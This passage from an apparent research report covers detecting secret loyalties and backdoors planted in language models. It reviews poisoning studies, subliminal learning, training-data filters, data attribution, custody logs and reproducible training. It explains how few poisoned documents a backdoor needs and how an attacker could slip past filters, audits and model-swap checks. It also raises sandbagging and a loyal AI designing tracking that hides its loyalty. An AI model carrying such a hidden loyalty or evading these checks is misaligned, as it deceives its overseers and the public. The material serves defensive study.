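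Planted behaviours can also wear off easily. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied models that withhold security flaws in computer code when a weaker checker would be unlikely to find them. Models built by several earlier methods revealed the flaws under persistent questioning, and most also did so after a little unrelated training. In one test, that training was only 16 steps on answers in the style of a pirate. The researchers built a sturdier model that resists questioning and holds up better, though only partly, under further training. They don't claim it would survive methods they didn't try.

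Success on a fragile test model is therefore weak evidence that an audit would work on a robust one. Fragility would also be a problem for a real attacker. If a loyalty wears off as easily as most of these behaviours, an insider who plants it before months of further training will probably lose it, as Banerjee suggested. The insider would then have to make it much sturdier than the behaviours in most published test models, or insert it shortly before release, when fewer people and changes come between the insider's work and the finished model.

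Auditors could also test a suspect model by retraining it on harmless text, though this works better for detecting sandbagging than loyalty. If retraining removes sandbagging, the model shows an ability it had been hiding and the auditor can measure the improvement, whereas removing a narrow loyalty only stops behavior that the auditor had never seen.

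## Experiments that search the training data for planted examples

All the methods described so far start from a finished model, and most do badly when the auditor does not already suspect a particular person or faction. But if someone planted a loyalty by adding training examples, those examples had to show the model whom to favour and when, so an auditor who can read the training data may find both there.

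In the usual search, a classifier (a small model that sorts texts into categories) or a language model scores the training examples one at a time for how worrying they look. People then read the highest-scoring examples and judge whether anyone tampered with the data.

### The search in Lamerton and Roger's study

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger searched the training data of their loyal test models for the planted conversations. They had mixed these with real chats between the public and a chatbot, in three different proportions. They drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate them as training data, from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning). The instructions did not mention loyalty or any politician.

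| Share of the data that was planted | Conversations scored 5 | Planted ones among them | 95% range for the true proportion | Chance of doing this well by picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 36–92% | 0.05% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 23–88% | 0.2% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 6–79% | 9% |

The last two columns apply standard formulas to the study's counts. They show that Haiku picked out planted conversations better than chance in the two richer mixtures, but the counts are far too small to show how precise it is. In the weakest mixture, one hit in three could easily be luck.

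The study doesn't report how many planted conversations Haiku missed. A sample of 100 from the mixture with the most planted conversations should contain about 12 of them, but only 5 got the top score. The other two samples should contain about 6, of which 3 got the top score, and about 3, of which 1 did. So roughly half or more of the planted conversations probably scored 4 or lower. Some of those lower scores may be correct, because the researchers' training set included counter-examples in which the model properly refuses.

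Lamerton and Roger still call this kind of monitoring "a primary line of defence" because a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. Whoever reads it sees the politician's name and the sort of user the model encourages, which their black-box audits never uncovered unless the auditor already had the name. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that the defender also has an advantage in timing, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first and the defender can inspect them afterwards with whatever tools have appeared since.

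The test was easy, though, because the planted conversations encouraged violence and the rest were ordinary chats. Real fine-tuning data contains many conversations about violence, which developers use to teach refusal. And if a loyalty consisted of rating one company's bids slightly too highly, no single example would look alarming.

### How few documents a simple backdoor needs

Even the weakest mixture, at 3.125%, contained far more poison than some attacks need. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in their pretraining data. The documents taught a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much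 clean text as the smallest.

In the largest model's data, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text, about 20,000 times less than the planted share in the weakest mixture Haiku searched. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make bigger models harder to poison. When Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also hardly changed the result.

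The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted made models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler behaviour than loyalty to a person or faction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages of training.

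Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more complicated behaviour, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion word fragments, about 240 times as much text as Souly's 250 documents. The backdoor survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the best-performing set-up, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. With another type of trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. When they cut the poison to one part in 200,000, close to the amount in Souly's experiments, the success rate was still above zero. The poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on ordinary benchmarks,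 so a capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

### From 250 documents to 60,000 conversations

Lamerton and Roger used 60,237 training conversations to produce a loyalty that showed about 70% of the time. That number isn't directly comparable with Souly's 250, which comes from training a new model rather than fine-tuning a finished one. But they also trained the same 7B model, in the same way, to give one fixed reply to one fixed phrase. That backdoor took hold between 640 and 832 examples and worked every time by 896. The loyalty took about 67 times as many examples and worked less reliably. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour.

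If more complex loyalties keep requiring more planted data, a loyalty that lets the model choose how to serve its principal should require even more. That would make the planted examples easier to find, particularly in fine-tuning, where datasets are small. The open model OLMo 2, for example, had 378,341 examples in its last stage of training, and 60,000 planted conversations would equal 16% of that. An insider would have trouble explaining so much unfamiliar material to colleagues who saw it. The same 60,000 conversations would be very hard to notice in a pretraining corpus of trillions of word fragments.

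However, nobody has shown that 60,000 conversations is the minimum, and an attacker with better data might need fewer. Larger models also seem to learn planted behaviour from less data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones picked up malicious behaviour from small amounts of poison more quickly, and Hu's results also rose with model size. A frontier model already has a lot of information about what would benefit a head of state, so training may only need to make it pursue those benefits. Some of the 60,000 conversations also trained the model not to act on its loyalty in most situations, which a broad loyalty wouldn't require. Until somebody measures the minimum for a large model, the gap is only weak grounds for optimism.

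### A filter's errors when the target is rare

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an attacker has planted 250 documents among 100 million. A filter catches 90% of planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones, which would be an impressive filter. It produces

250 × 0.9 = 225 correct flags

99,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false flags

Only about one flag in 445 is real.

A company that only wants a clean model can discard everything flagged without anyone reading it. That removes 0.1% of the data and leaves 25 planted documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly's experiments. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that to get 250 documents past a filter that stops 99.9% of poison, an attacker needs about 287 million poisoned word fragments, which is 0.00029% of the data for a frontier model trained on 100 trillion fragments. They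 also warn that a filter at this scale would discard a lot of good text, which hurts the model's abilities.

An auditor who only wants to know whether somebody has tampered with the data has an easier task, because finding one planted document may be enough. The table shows how many randomly chosen flagged documents a person would have to read in the illustrative case.

| Clean documents wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are real | Flags to read for a 95% chance of meeting a planted document |
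|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000,000 | 0.02% | about 13,300 |
| 0.1% | about 100,000 | 0.2% | about 1,330 |
| 0.01% | about 10,200 | 2.2% | about 135 |

Checking 1,330 flags at a minute each would take about three working days. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) puts the cost of having a language model judge all of OLMo 2's 378,341 examples at $500. At that price, 100 million documents would cost about $130,000. So false alarms make the search laborious but not hopeless for a frontier company.

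The 90% assumption is the most worrying one. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones, a far easier ratio than 250 in 100 million. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. Reading more flags doesn't help if the filter catches no poisoned examples. Reviewers must also recognise a planted document when it is flagged, which is hard because an admiring article about a politician looks much the same whether a plotter or a supporter wrote it.

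Companies can test their training data filters by planting known bad examples and counting how many the filters flag, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. These tests would also reveal if an insider had secretly replaced a filter with a worse one. The count only shows how well a filter catches the kinds of poison the testers thought of, and the test models in earlier sections have the same limitation.

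### Traits that pass through unrelated data

These searches rely on a planted example differing visibly from the examples around it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that it doesn't have to, an effect they named subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" much more often than before, though none of its training examples mentioned an animal.

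The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start as copies of the same model. A teacher that prefers cats chooses slightly different numbers than the unaltered model would. Training the student to reproduce those choices changes its weights, and if it started with the same weights as the teacher, the change seems to give it the preference too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers.

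Neither a human reader nor a filter based on meaning would flag the number lists. Traits more relevant to loyalty can also be transmitted this way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which the data shifted a model's sentiment towards political figures. Other research from 2025 and 2026 also found that content-based filters are not enough to keep poisoned examples out of training data.

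AI companies increasingly train models on text that their earlier models wrote, so a secretly loyal model might pass its loyalty to its successor through maths exercises or computer code. Nobody has demonstrated this for loyalty to a person, and the effect may be too unstable to transmit it. Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared only with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the model, and not when they let all the weights change. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a student model trained under a particular system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with no prompt. Its rate before training was 8.9%.

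An inherited loyalty would not be much use if it disappeared when the operator changed the system prompt. But Hu, Koyejo and Potts changed how they trained the student and got the effect in models that had previously shown none, so its absence in one set-up is poor evidence that it would be absent in another. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to record which model wrote each synthetic example and to be especially careful with text written by the model they are training.

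### Recovering a hidden trait from the data

Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning when they wrote their report. By September 2026 there was one. Hu, Koyejo and Potts start from the observation that a teacher with a system prompt writes exactly the data that this prompt makes likely. They leave the model's weights alone and look for the prompt s that minimises

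L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s)

where x is a question in the dataset, y is the answer recorded there, and p is the probability the original model gives to that answer under prompt s. In theory the teacher's real prompt gives the lowest value. Trying every possible prompt is out of the question, so their method first finds a string of numbers that does the job of a prompt, asks the model to put it into words, and keeps the sentences that best fit the data.

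The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The best existing method did so in 7, and seven others never did. A model given a recovered prompt chose the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the teacher's real prompt and about 5% with the default prompt. The method sometimes found the trait even in data that did not change the student. It still found the trait when the researchers mixed in unrelated data, as long as the mixture affected the student's behaviour. It was less reliable when they had instilled the trait by adjusting the teacher's activations.

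The method is attractive for loyalty audits because the auditor needs no list of suspects. A company could run it on each batch of synthetic data and read the sentence it produces, which might name a politician. But love of cats is a simple trait that affects everything the teacher writes. A loyalty that is dormant while the teacher writes maths exercises might leave no trace in them that the method could find, although it might then not pass to the student either.

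*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also looks for traits nobody has named in advance, by comparing the changes that several datasets from one teacher make to a student. The method assumes that a trait pushes every change in the same direction, while useful skills vary between datasets. A loyalty planted in a single dataset would break that assumption. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies traits from the change in the student's weights, without the data, which would suit an auditor who is denied access to the company's datasets.

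Filters aimed at ordinary backdoors have improved too, but they are less suited to finding secret loyalties. *SCOUT* (2025) searches training examples for individual words that consistently push a model's predictions towards one outcome. This works if the attacker relies on a trigger word, but Lamerton and Roger's models activated for a kind of user, whom planted conversations could describe in many ways.

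### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

An investigator who has already seen suspicious behaviour can look for the training examples that taught it to the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. One searches the training data for passages that match the model's output almost word for word, which finds only text the model has memorised. The other estimates how much each example changed the model's weights in the direction of the behaviour, and can find influential examples that share no wording with the output.

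Xiao and Aranguri used a cheaper relative of the second approach on OLMo 2, whose developer has published its data and checkpoints. In the last stage of its training, each example consists of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. They compared checkpoints from before and after that stage. For a question where the two checkpoints behaved differently, they computed

v = a(new answer) − a(old answer)

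where a is the average of the earlier checkpoint's internal activations while it reads an answer. For every training example they computed the same kind of difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The examples whose difference pointed most nearly in the direction of v were the suspects.

The comparison revealed a fault that Xiao and Aranguri had not been looking for. OLMo 2 refused harmful requests, but complied about 7% of the time when the request came with a harmless instruction such as a word limit. To test whether the top-ranked examples caused this, they removed the top 30,000, about 8% of the data, and repeated the training, which made the fault 63% rarer. When they instead kept those examples and swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it became 78% rarer. Ranking the whole dataset took 12 hours on one processor and cost about $30, compared with $320 for a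 method based on weight changes.

This is much stronger evidence than a score alone because retraining shows that the examples caused the behaviour. But removing them left more than a third of the fault unexplained, so either the ranking missed some of the causes or the rest lay elsewhere.

The same method could help with a case like Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. xAI could collect the questions that set off the searches, run them through an earlier checkpoint, and rank the training examples by how far they pushed the model towards looking up its owner. But the method can't trace a loyalty that nobody has seen in action. Xiao and Aranguri found the fault they studied because they used a sample of real users' questions, which often include a word limit. They would probably not have found a loyalty triggered only by an extremist supporter of one politician.

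Work on tracing deliberately poisoned data is at an earlier stage. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) searches for the training files responsible after someone reports that a coding model has suggested malicious code. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) sets a harder test for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, in which the method must pick out the planted examples from harmless ones that contain the same trigger words. It argues that the results depend heavily on how the investigator specifies the behaviour. A search for planted loyalty to a politician would face the same difficulty, since thousands of innocent documents mention the politician too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that with subliminal data, the investigator might find the right examples and still not see why they mattered.

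An insider might also try to distort the tracing results. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) observes that researchers rarely test data attribution methods against people who manipulate the scores. Published success rates therefore come mostly from tests in which nobody was trying to shift the blame to other data.

Finding the examples doesn't settle whether anyone meant harm. In OLMo 2's case, an automatic grader had scored some answers that complied with harmful requests above refusals, and the model learned to comply from those scores, though nobody had planted anything. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters poison from mixed image and text data, explicitly warns against treating a removed example as proof that its contributor meant harm. To tell deliberate planting from a grader's mistake, investigators need logs showing who added the examples.

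## Records of training data and of changes to the model

If a company kept good records, an investigator who finds a suspicious training example can look up whether it came from a web crawl, a contractor or an employee, when it arrived, and who approved its use. Police keep similar records for physical evidence. Everyone who handles an item signs for it, and a gap in the signatures is a reason to distrust it.

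Auditors can also use records to detect whether somebody has replaced the audited model with a different one, an attack that leaves no trace in the training data.

### The parts of a custody record

Most of the record relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. A company that recorded a dataset's hash can therefore check months later whether the dataset has changed.

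A single hash of a huge dataset shows that something changed, but not what. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper about tampering with models that classify sounds, uses a tree of hashes instead. Adapted to text, each example i gets its own hash

ℓᵢ = H(idᵢ ‖ textᵢ ‖ sourceᵢ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the pieces are joined end to end. The program then hashes these results in pairs, hashes the pairs of pairs, and continues until one number remains, called the root. Changing any example changes the root. To prove that one example belongs to a dataset of N examples, the company has to reveal only about log₂N hashes, which is 27 for 100 million examples. An auditor can therefore check one example without seeing the others, which helps when the company treats its data as a trade secret.

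The person responsible for a file signs it with a private key, because a hash doesn't show who made the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes a pipeline in which each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it, and the training program stops if the root doesn't match. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, an existing software-signing system that ties signatures to a login identity and keeps them in a log that anyone checking the software can consult.

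Such a log should be append-only, meaning that people can add entries but not change old ones. A common way to achieve this is to build each entry from the one before it:

eₜ = H(eₜ₋₁ ‖ recordₜ)

Anyone who alters an old record has to recompute every later entry, and a person who kept a copy of a later entry will notice. But if the company holds the only copy, whoever runs the log can rewrite it from the altered record onwards without anyone noticing. The company therefore needs to publish the latest value regularly somewhere outside its control.

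Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve every model release and every change to a dataset or data filter. Someone independent should then confirm that the released model matches the approved checkpoint. They also recommend write-once storage, copies in different places, and regular re-hashing of the stored data. The system prompt needs the same protection as the weights, since a malicious prompt could contain the password for a backdoor.

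Security agencies already recommend much of this. In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published joint voluntary guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security*, which covers digital signatures, secure storage and tracking where data came from. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), its recommendations include signed, append-only ledgers and detailed records of how organisations obtained and modified their data. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), an Intel Labs proposal for recording a model's whole history, notes that the popular programs for tracking training experiments typically keep unauthenticated records. An auditor can't distinguish a true entry in such records from one that somebody invented or changed later.

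### One training example, from its source to the model

Suppose a contractor writes a conversation in which an official asks which of two firms should repair a bridge, and an AI company buys the conversation for fine-tuning.

The company hashes the conversation when it arrives, along with the contractor's name and the date. The record doesn't cover anything earlier, so it wouldn't show whether the contractor had employed someone with a grudge or copied the answer from a chatbot. Banerjee and Aarne advise extra scrutiny of purchased data, and say that researchers still need to work out how suppliers could credibly vouch for it.

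Next, the company's software corrects the formatting, removes a phone number and runs a filter. The edited text has a new hash, so the old hash can't be used to verify it. The log has to link the old text to the new by recording both hashes, which version of the software made the change, and who ran it. The record can easily become incomplete here. If employees often fix files by hand, the log will contain many unexplained changes, and a malicious one will look like the rest.

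A second employee then approves the finished dataset. If it contains 60,000 conversations, that person has probably read a few dozen of them. The signature shows that somebody agreed to include the dataset. If the dataset contains something bad, at least two people must have been careless or complicit.

The record usually becomes much weaker once training begins. The log lists the datasets that the company approved, but the training program might also load a file that isn't on the list. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says that provenance can establish which datasets were eligible, but that showing which batches the program used takes a separate proof. *SciCheck* (2026) says that most integrity tools for machine learning check the data and not the training process, and that none of them produces a record an outsider could audit independently.

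Spoczynski and colleagues propose closing this gap with trusted hardware, which runs a program in isolation and signs a statement of which program it ran. They cite a system for fine-tuning language models on such hardware that lost less than 10% of its speed. Their own tests used two small models, so the overhead of recording a frontier training run this way is unknown. The alternative is to repeat some or all of the training and compare the results.

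During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to check them against. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally store the weights, data batch, random seeds and other details at every step, but they concede that this would probably take too much storage. For example, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so 100,000 snapshots would need 200,000 terabytes. Hashes of all those snapshots would fit in about 3 megabytes, but a hash is useful only to someone who can reproduce the snapshot. A company that kept only hashes for the steps between two saved checkpoints would still have to rerun that part of the training to learn what happened.

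Finally, the company audits a checkpoint, signs it and loads it onto thousands of servers, where an attacker could replace it. Periodically hashing the weights on those servers would reveal a replacement, provided that the attacker doesn't control the hashing software. Banerjee and Aarne suggest ideally running the check through a separate channel enforced by hardware. Companies also often compress a model before serving it, which changes the hash, so the record must cover the compression. If auditors tested the uncompressed version, they need to know that nothing else was done to it.

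### Three levels of protection

In a January 2026 Forethought note on data poisoning, Davidson describes three situations a company could be in, called Plans A, B and C, depending on which of these protections it has.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It reliably prevents anyone from replacing the deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
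| It tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |
| Share of additional research effort Davidson would give it | about 40% | about 55% | about 5% |

Under Plan C an attacker doesn't need to deceive the auditors at all. He can fine-tune a loyal copy of the model somewhere else, wait for the real one to pass its audit, and swap them. For small probabilities, the chance of ending up with a loyal model in use is roughly

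R ≈ p × m + s

where p is the chance that somebody trained a loyalty into the audited model, m is the chance that the audit misses it, and s is the chance that somebody replaces the model afterwards. If p is 5%, m is 40% and s is 2%, all invented numbers, then R is about 4%. A perfect audit would make m zero and still leave R at 2%. Davidson therefore thinks researchers can contribute to Plan C mainly by building alarming demonstrations that might push companies to do better.

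Plan B removes s and leaves the auditors to find whatever the attacker trained into the model. The attacker can use any amount of untracked data and any password, while the auditors have only the finished model. Davidson suggests several ways to help them, such as giving them much more computing power than the attacker, letting them retrain the model after the attacker has finished, or telling them which principal to look for, though nobody will tell them this in real life. He expects Plan B to fail eventually, because models will get better at hiding secrets, and would accept it only as a stopgap while a company builds the tracking for Plan A.

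Black-box audits may fail sooner than Davidson thought. He wrote in January that they could "probably" catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. In May, Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits caught nothing unless the auditors already had the principal's name. The loyalties in those tests were narrow, and Davidson may have had broader ones in mind, but an attacker can choose a narrow one.

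He thinks companies will probably have reached Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because very capable AI will speed up the engineering. Relying on this is risky. If an AI system builds the tracking, and somebody made that system loyal before the tracking existed, it could design the tracking to hide that loyalty. Tracking that starts late also can't show that the older models that wrote some of the training data were trustworthy.

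### What a complete record proves

If every example in the log has a source and an approval, and trusted hardware or a repeated run confirms that training used nothing else, then no undeclared data entered the model. This rules out data secretly added by an insider or by an outsider who broke into the data store, but it doesn't show that the declared data is harmless. The fault that Xiao and Aranguri traced in OLMo 2 came from examples its developer had deliberately included and published. Planted examples can also have a recorded source and approval. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the resulting behaviour looked like.

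The record still makes planted data much easier to find, because it lets the auditor examine each source separately. In the earlier illustration of a filter searching 100 million documents for 250 planted ones, only about one flag in 445 was real. Suppose all 250 came from one supplier that delivered 1,000 documents, and the log shows which documents came from that supplier. The filter would flag about 226 of the 1,000, compared with about one in a clean batch of the same size. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the documents across many suppliers, but would then need access to all of them.

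A saved, dated record also shows the company whom to question, which should deter an employee who expects an investigation. An outsider who planted text on a public website through an anonymous account has less to fear, because the record would identify only the website.

Attackers who understand a filter can write data that passes it. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore keep the filters secret even inside the company and have separate teams work on different stages, so that no single insider understands the whole. They acknowledge that this slows the work, might make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who see everything. They expect many of their security measures to meet resistance because of such slowdowns, and recommend research into versions that get in developers' way less.

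Everything above assumes that the people who run the log are honest. Spoczynski and colleagues' system is meant to catch dishonest cloud providers, model libraries and developers, but it explicitly relies on the honesty of whoever operates the log and whoever checks it, and it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. Those assumptions suit a bank checking a model it has bought from a start-up. With a secret loyalty, however, the log's operator may work for the principal, or be the principal. Requiring two signatures does not solve this if an executive can order an employee to sign, because a signature proves only that somebody used a particular key.

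### Text and tasks with no outside source

For a web page, the log can record an address and a date, and an auditor can sometimes compare the stored text with an independent archive. Model-written text has no outside original to compare, because another model generated it inside the company from a prompt and random sampling.

A useful record of model-written training text needs the hash of the model that wrote it and the exact prompt that model received. Subliminal learning shows why the prompt is necessary. A log entry for the cat-loving teacher's number lists could accurately read "number lists, written by our own model" and still omit the prompt that made the teacher love cats. The model that wrote the text may itself have been trained on text from an earlier model, so the auditor has to trace the records back through each generation. If the records for one model are missing, the auditor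 can't be sure about any model trained on its output, directly or through later generations.

Davidson raises a possible weakness here even in Plan A. An attacker with access to the unfinished model might use it to create harmless-looking examples midway through training. If that works, Davidson suggests that companies track and vet the origin of any data generated at that stage before adding it.

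Reinforcement learning is harder to document than a dataset because the model produces its attempts at tasks while it trains. The developer writes an environment, a program that sets the tasks and scores the attempts, and only this program can be hashed beforehand. A complete record would need every version of the environment, every version of the grader, and the scores each attempt received. If the grader is another AI model, it needs its own custody record. A reviewer reading only the attempts could easily overlook a changed scoring rule, because each attempt would look like ordinary work.

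Banerjee and Aarne point out that when a company trains a model on users' ratings, outsiders can influence the training without breaking into the company's systems. The company can log which accounts gave the ratings, but the accounts may be anonymous.

Developers also change how they train a frontier model during the run. *SciCheck* notes that automated machine learning treats a model's configuration and training procedure as an open search problem, so a provenance system can't require developers to fix the procedure in advance. An auditor then has no approved plan to compare the log with and must judge each change by the reason given for it.

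### What laboratories say they do

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the risks of frontier models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that the policies it first studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. A model can be secretly loyal to a person or faction without reaching any of these thresholds.

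In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security goals, Anthropic aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It would then keep central records of all critical AI development activities and use AI systems to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. One of its stated reasons is to make sure that insiders, attackers or AI models haven't manipulated its training. As of October 2026 this was still a goal, so the company didn't yet claim to have comprehensive records. Anthropic also doesn't say in the roadmap whether the records will include every training example and its source, which Plan A would require.

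Anthropic has made more progress against the replacement of models. *Previous goals*, its archive of targets it has met or dropped, explains that sophisticated attackers might modify models after training to sabotage the company or to make the models serve the attackers' own goals. In October 2026 the company reported a prototype that runs on production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the text fragments that pass between its internal systems, which caught one rare, harmless fault.

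If the prototype becomes a permanent check on every server, Anthropic will have much of what separates Plan B from Plan C. The evidence so far is the company's own description of it, with no published error rate and no account of anyone trying to defeat it. Checking the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, which is where the known tampering at xAI happened.

Anthropic also reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. The review found nothing that existing checks weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later repeat on another sample again flagged nothing. These results are mild evidence against crude tampering. But the review aimed to find flagrant conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so it would have passed examples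 that each looked acceptable, and a sample can miss a small planted batch.

To protect against insiders, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to the most sensitive environments. An employee who needs access would have to ask a colleague for it, for a limited time. Anthropic says this practice is already widespread at major technology companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy, Zvi reports that Anthropic's security must now protect against insiders, and that Anthropic recommends the whole industry protect against insiders, including chief executives.

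In February 2026 Anthropic also listed possible security projects that included a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles. It began two of those projects, but not the vetting pilot. The company may vet staff in other ways that it doesn't disclose, since it removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

Two other kinds of public document add little about custody. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, mostly present test results. Anthropic says its recent ones include evidence from examining the models' internals, but this evidence concerns the tested checkpoint, not how its training data arrived. Anthropic's published framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, covers the risk of sabotage by AI and the protection of model weights.

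### The European Union's summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

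The summary has to cover all stages of training, including fine-tuning. For text, the provider reports whether it used under a billion tokens, between a billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider names each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and lists the internet domains that supplied the most material (the top 10% for a large company). For commercially licensed data, it has to state only that it used such data and what type it was, such as text or images. It names other private datasets if they are already publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms. For AI-generated data, it names the models that produced the data if they are on the market, and describes any others.

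A planted set of examples would not show up in this kind of summary. If a company used 10 trillion fragments of text from public datasets, the summary would name only datasets with more than 300 billion. The 250 documents that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained fewer than 300,000. A list of domains wouldn't help either. A correct summary would have listed "github.com" as the source of the text that Pliny the Liberator planted in DeepSeek's training data.

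The Commission designed the summaries to help copyright holders and people whose personal data the companies use, not to detect tampering. To protect trade secrets, it left out individual works and the exact mix of sources. The AI Office checks whether a company has filled in the form properly, but not whether it used any specific piece of content.

A company that hid an entire source of training data would risk a fine. But the employee who fills in the form wouldn't have been told about data an insider planted, and could sign an inaccurate summary in good faith.

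## Re-running or proving a training run

Even a signed log only lists the data that a company says it used. The most direct way to check the log is to repeat the training. If an auditor starts from the same initial weights, runs the declared code on the declared data in the declared order, and gets exactly the released weights, then nothing undeclared shaped the model. A batch of examples that an insider had slipped in would have changed the weights, so the repeated run would not have matched the released model.

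Re-running a training run works as a check only if the auditor's weights exactly match the company's. If they are only close, the difference could be harmless noise or a small planted change, and it's hard to tell which. Ordinary training software gives only close matches when the auditor's hardware differs from the company's.

### Why two identical runs give different weights

Some of the randomness in training is easy to control. Developers set the initial weights at random and shuffle the examples, but the computer derives these choices from a starting number called the seed, so using the same seed on the same machine reproduces them.

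Arithmetic causes more trouble. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order of a long addition affects the total. On an imaginary machine that keeps three digits,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU types split it differently, so the last digits of the result differ. Each training step builds on the one before, so the differences grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU produced identical weights, but the weights differed across all three types.

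In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list several other causes of differences between runs that they had to remove. Some processors multiply and add in one operation that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, and NVIDIA's by default do not. Different chips also turn the same seed into different random numbers. The order of the training examples usually changes if the developer adds machines to the cluster.

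### Schemes that accept an approximate match

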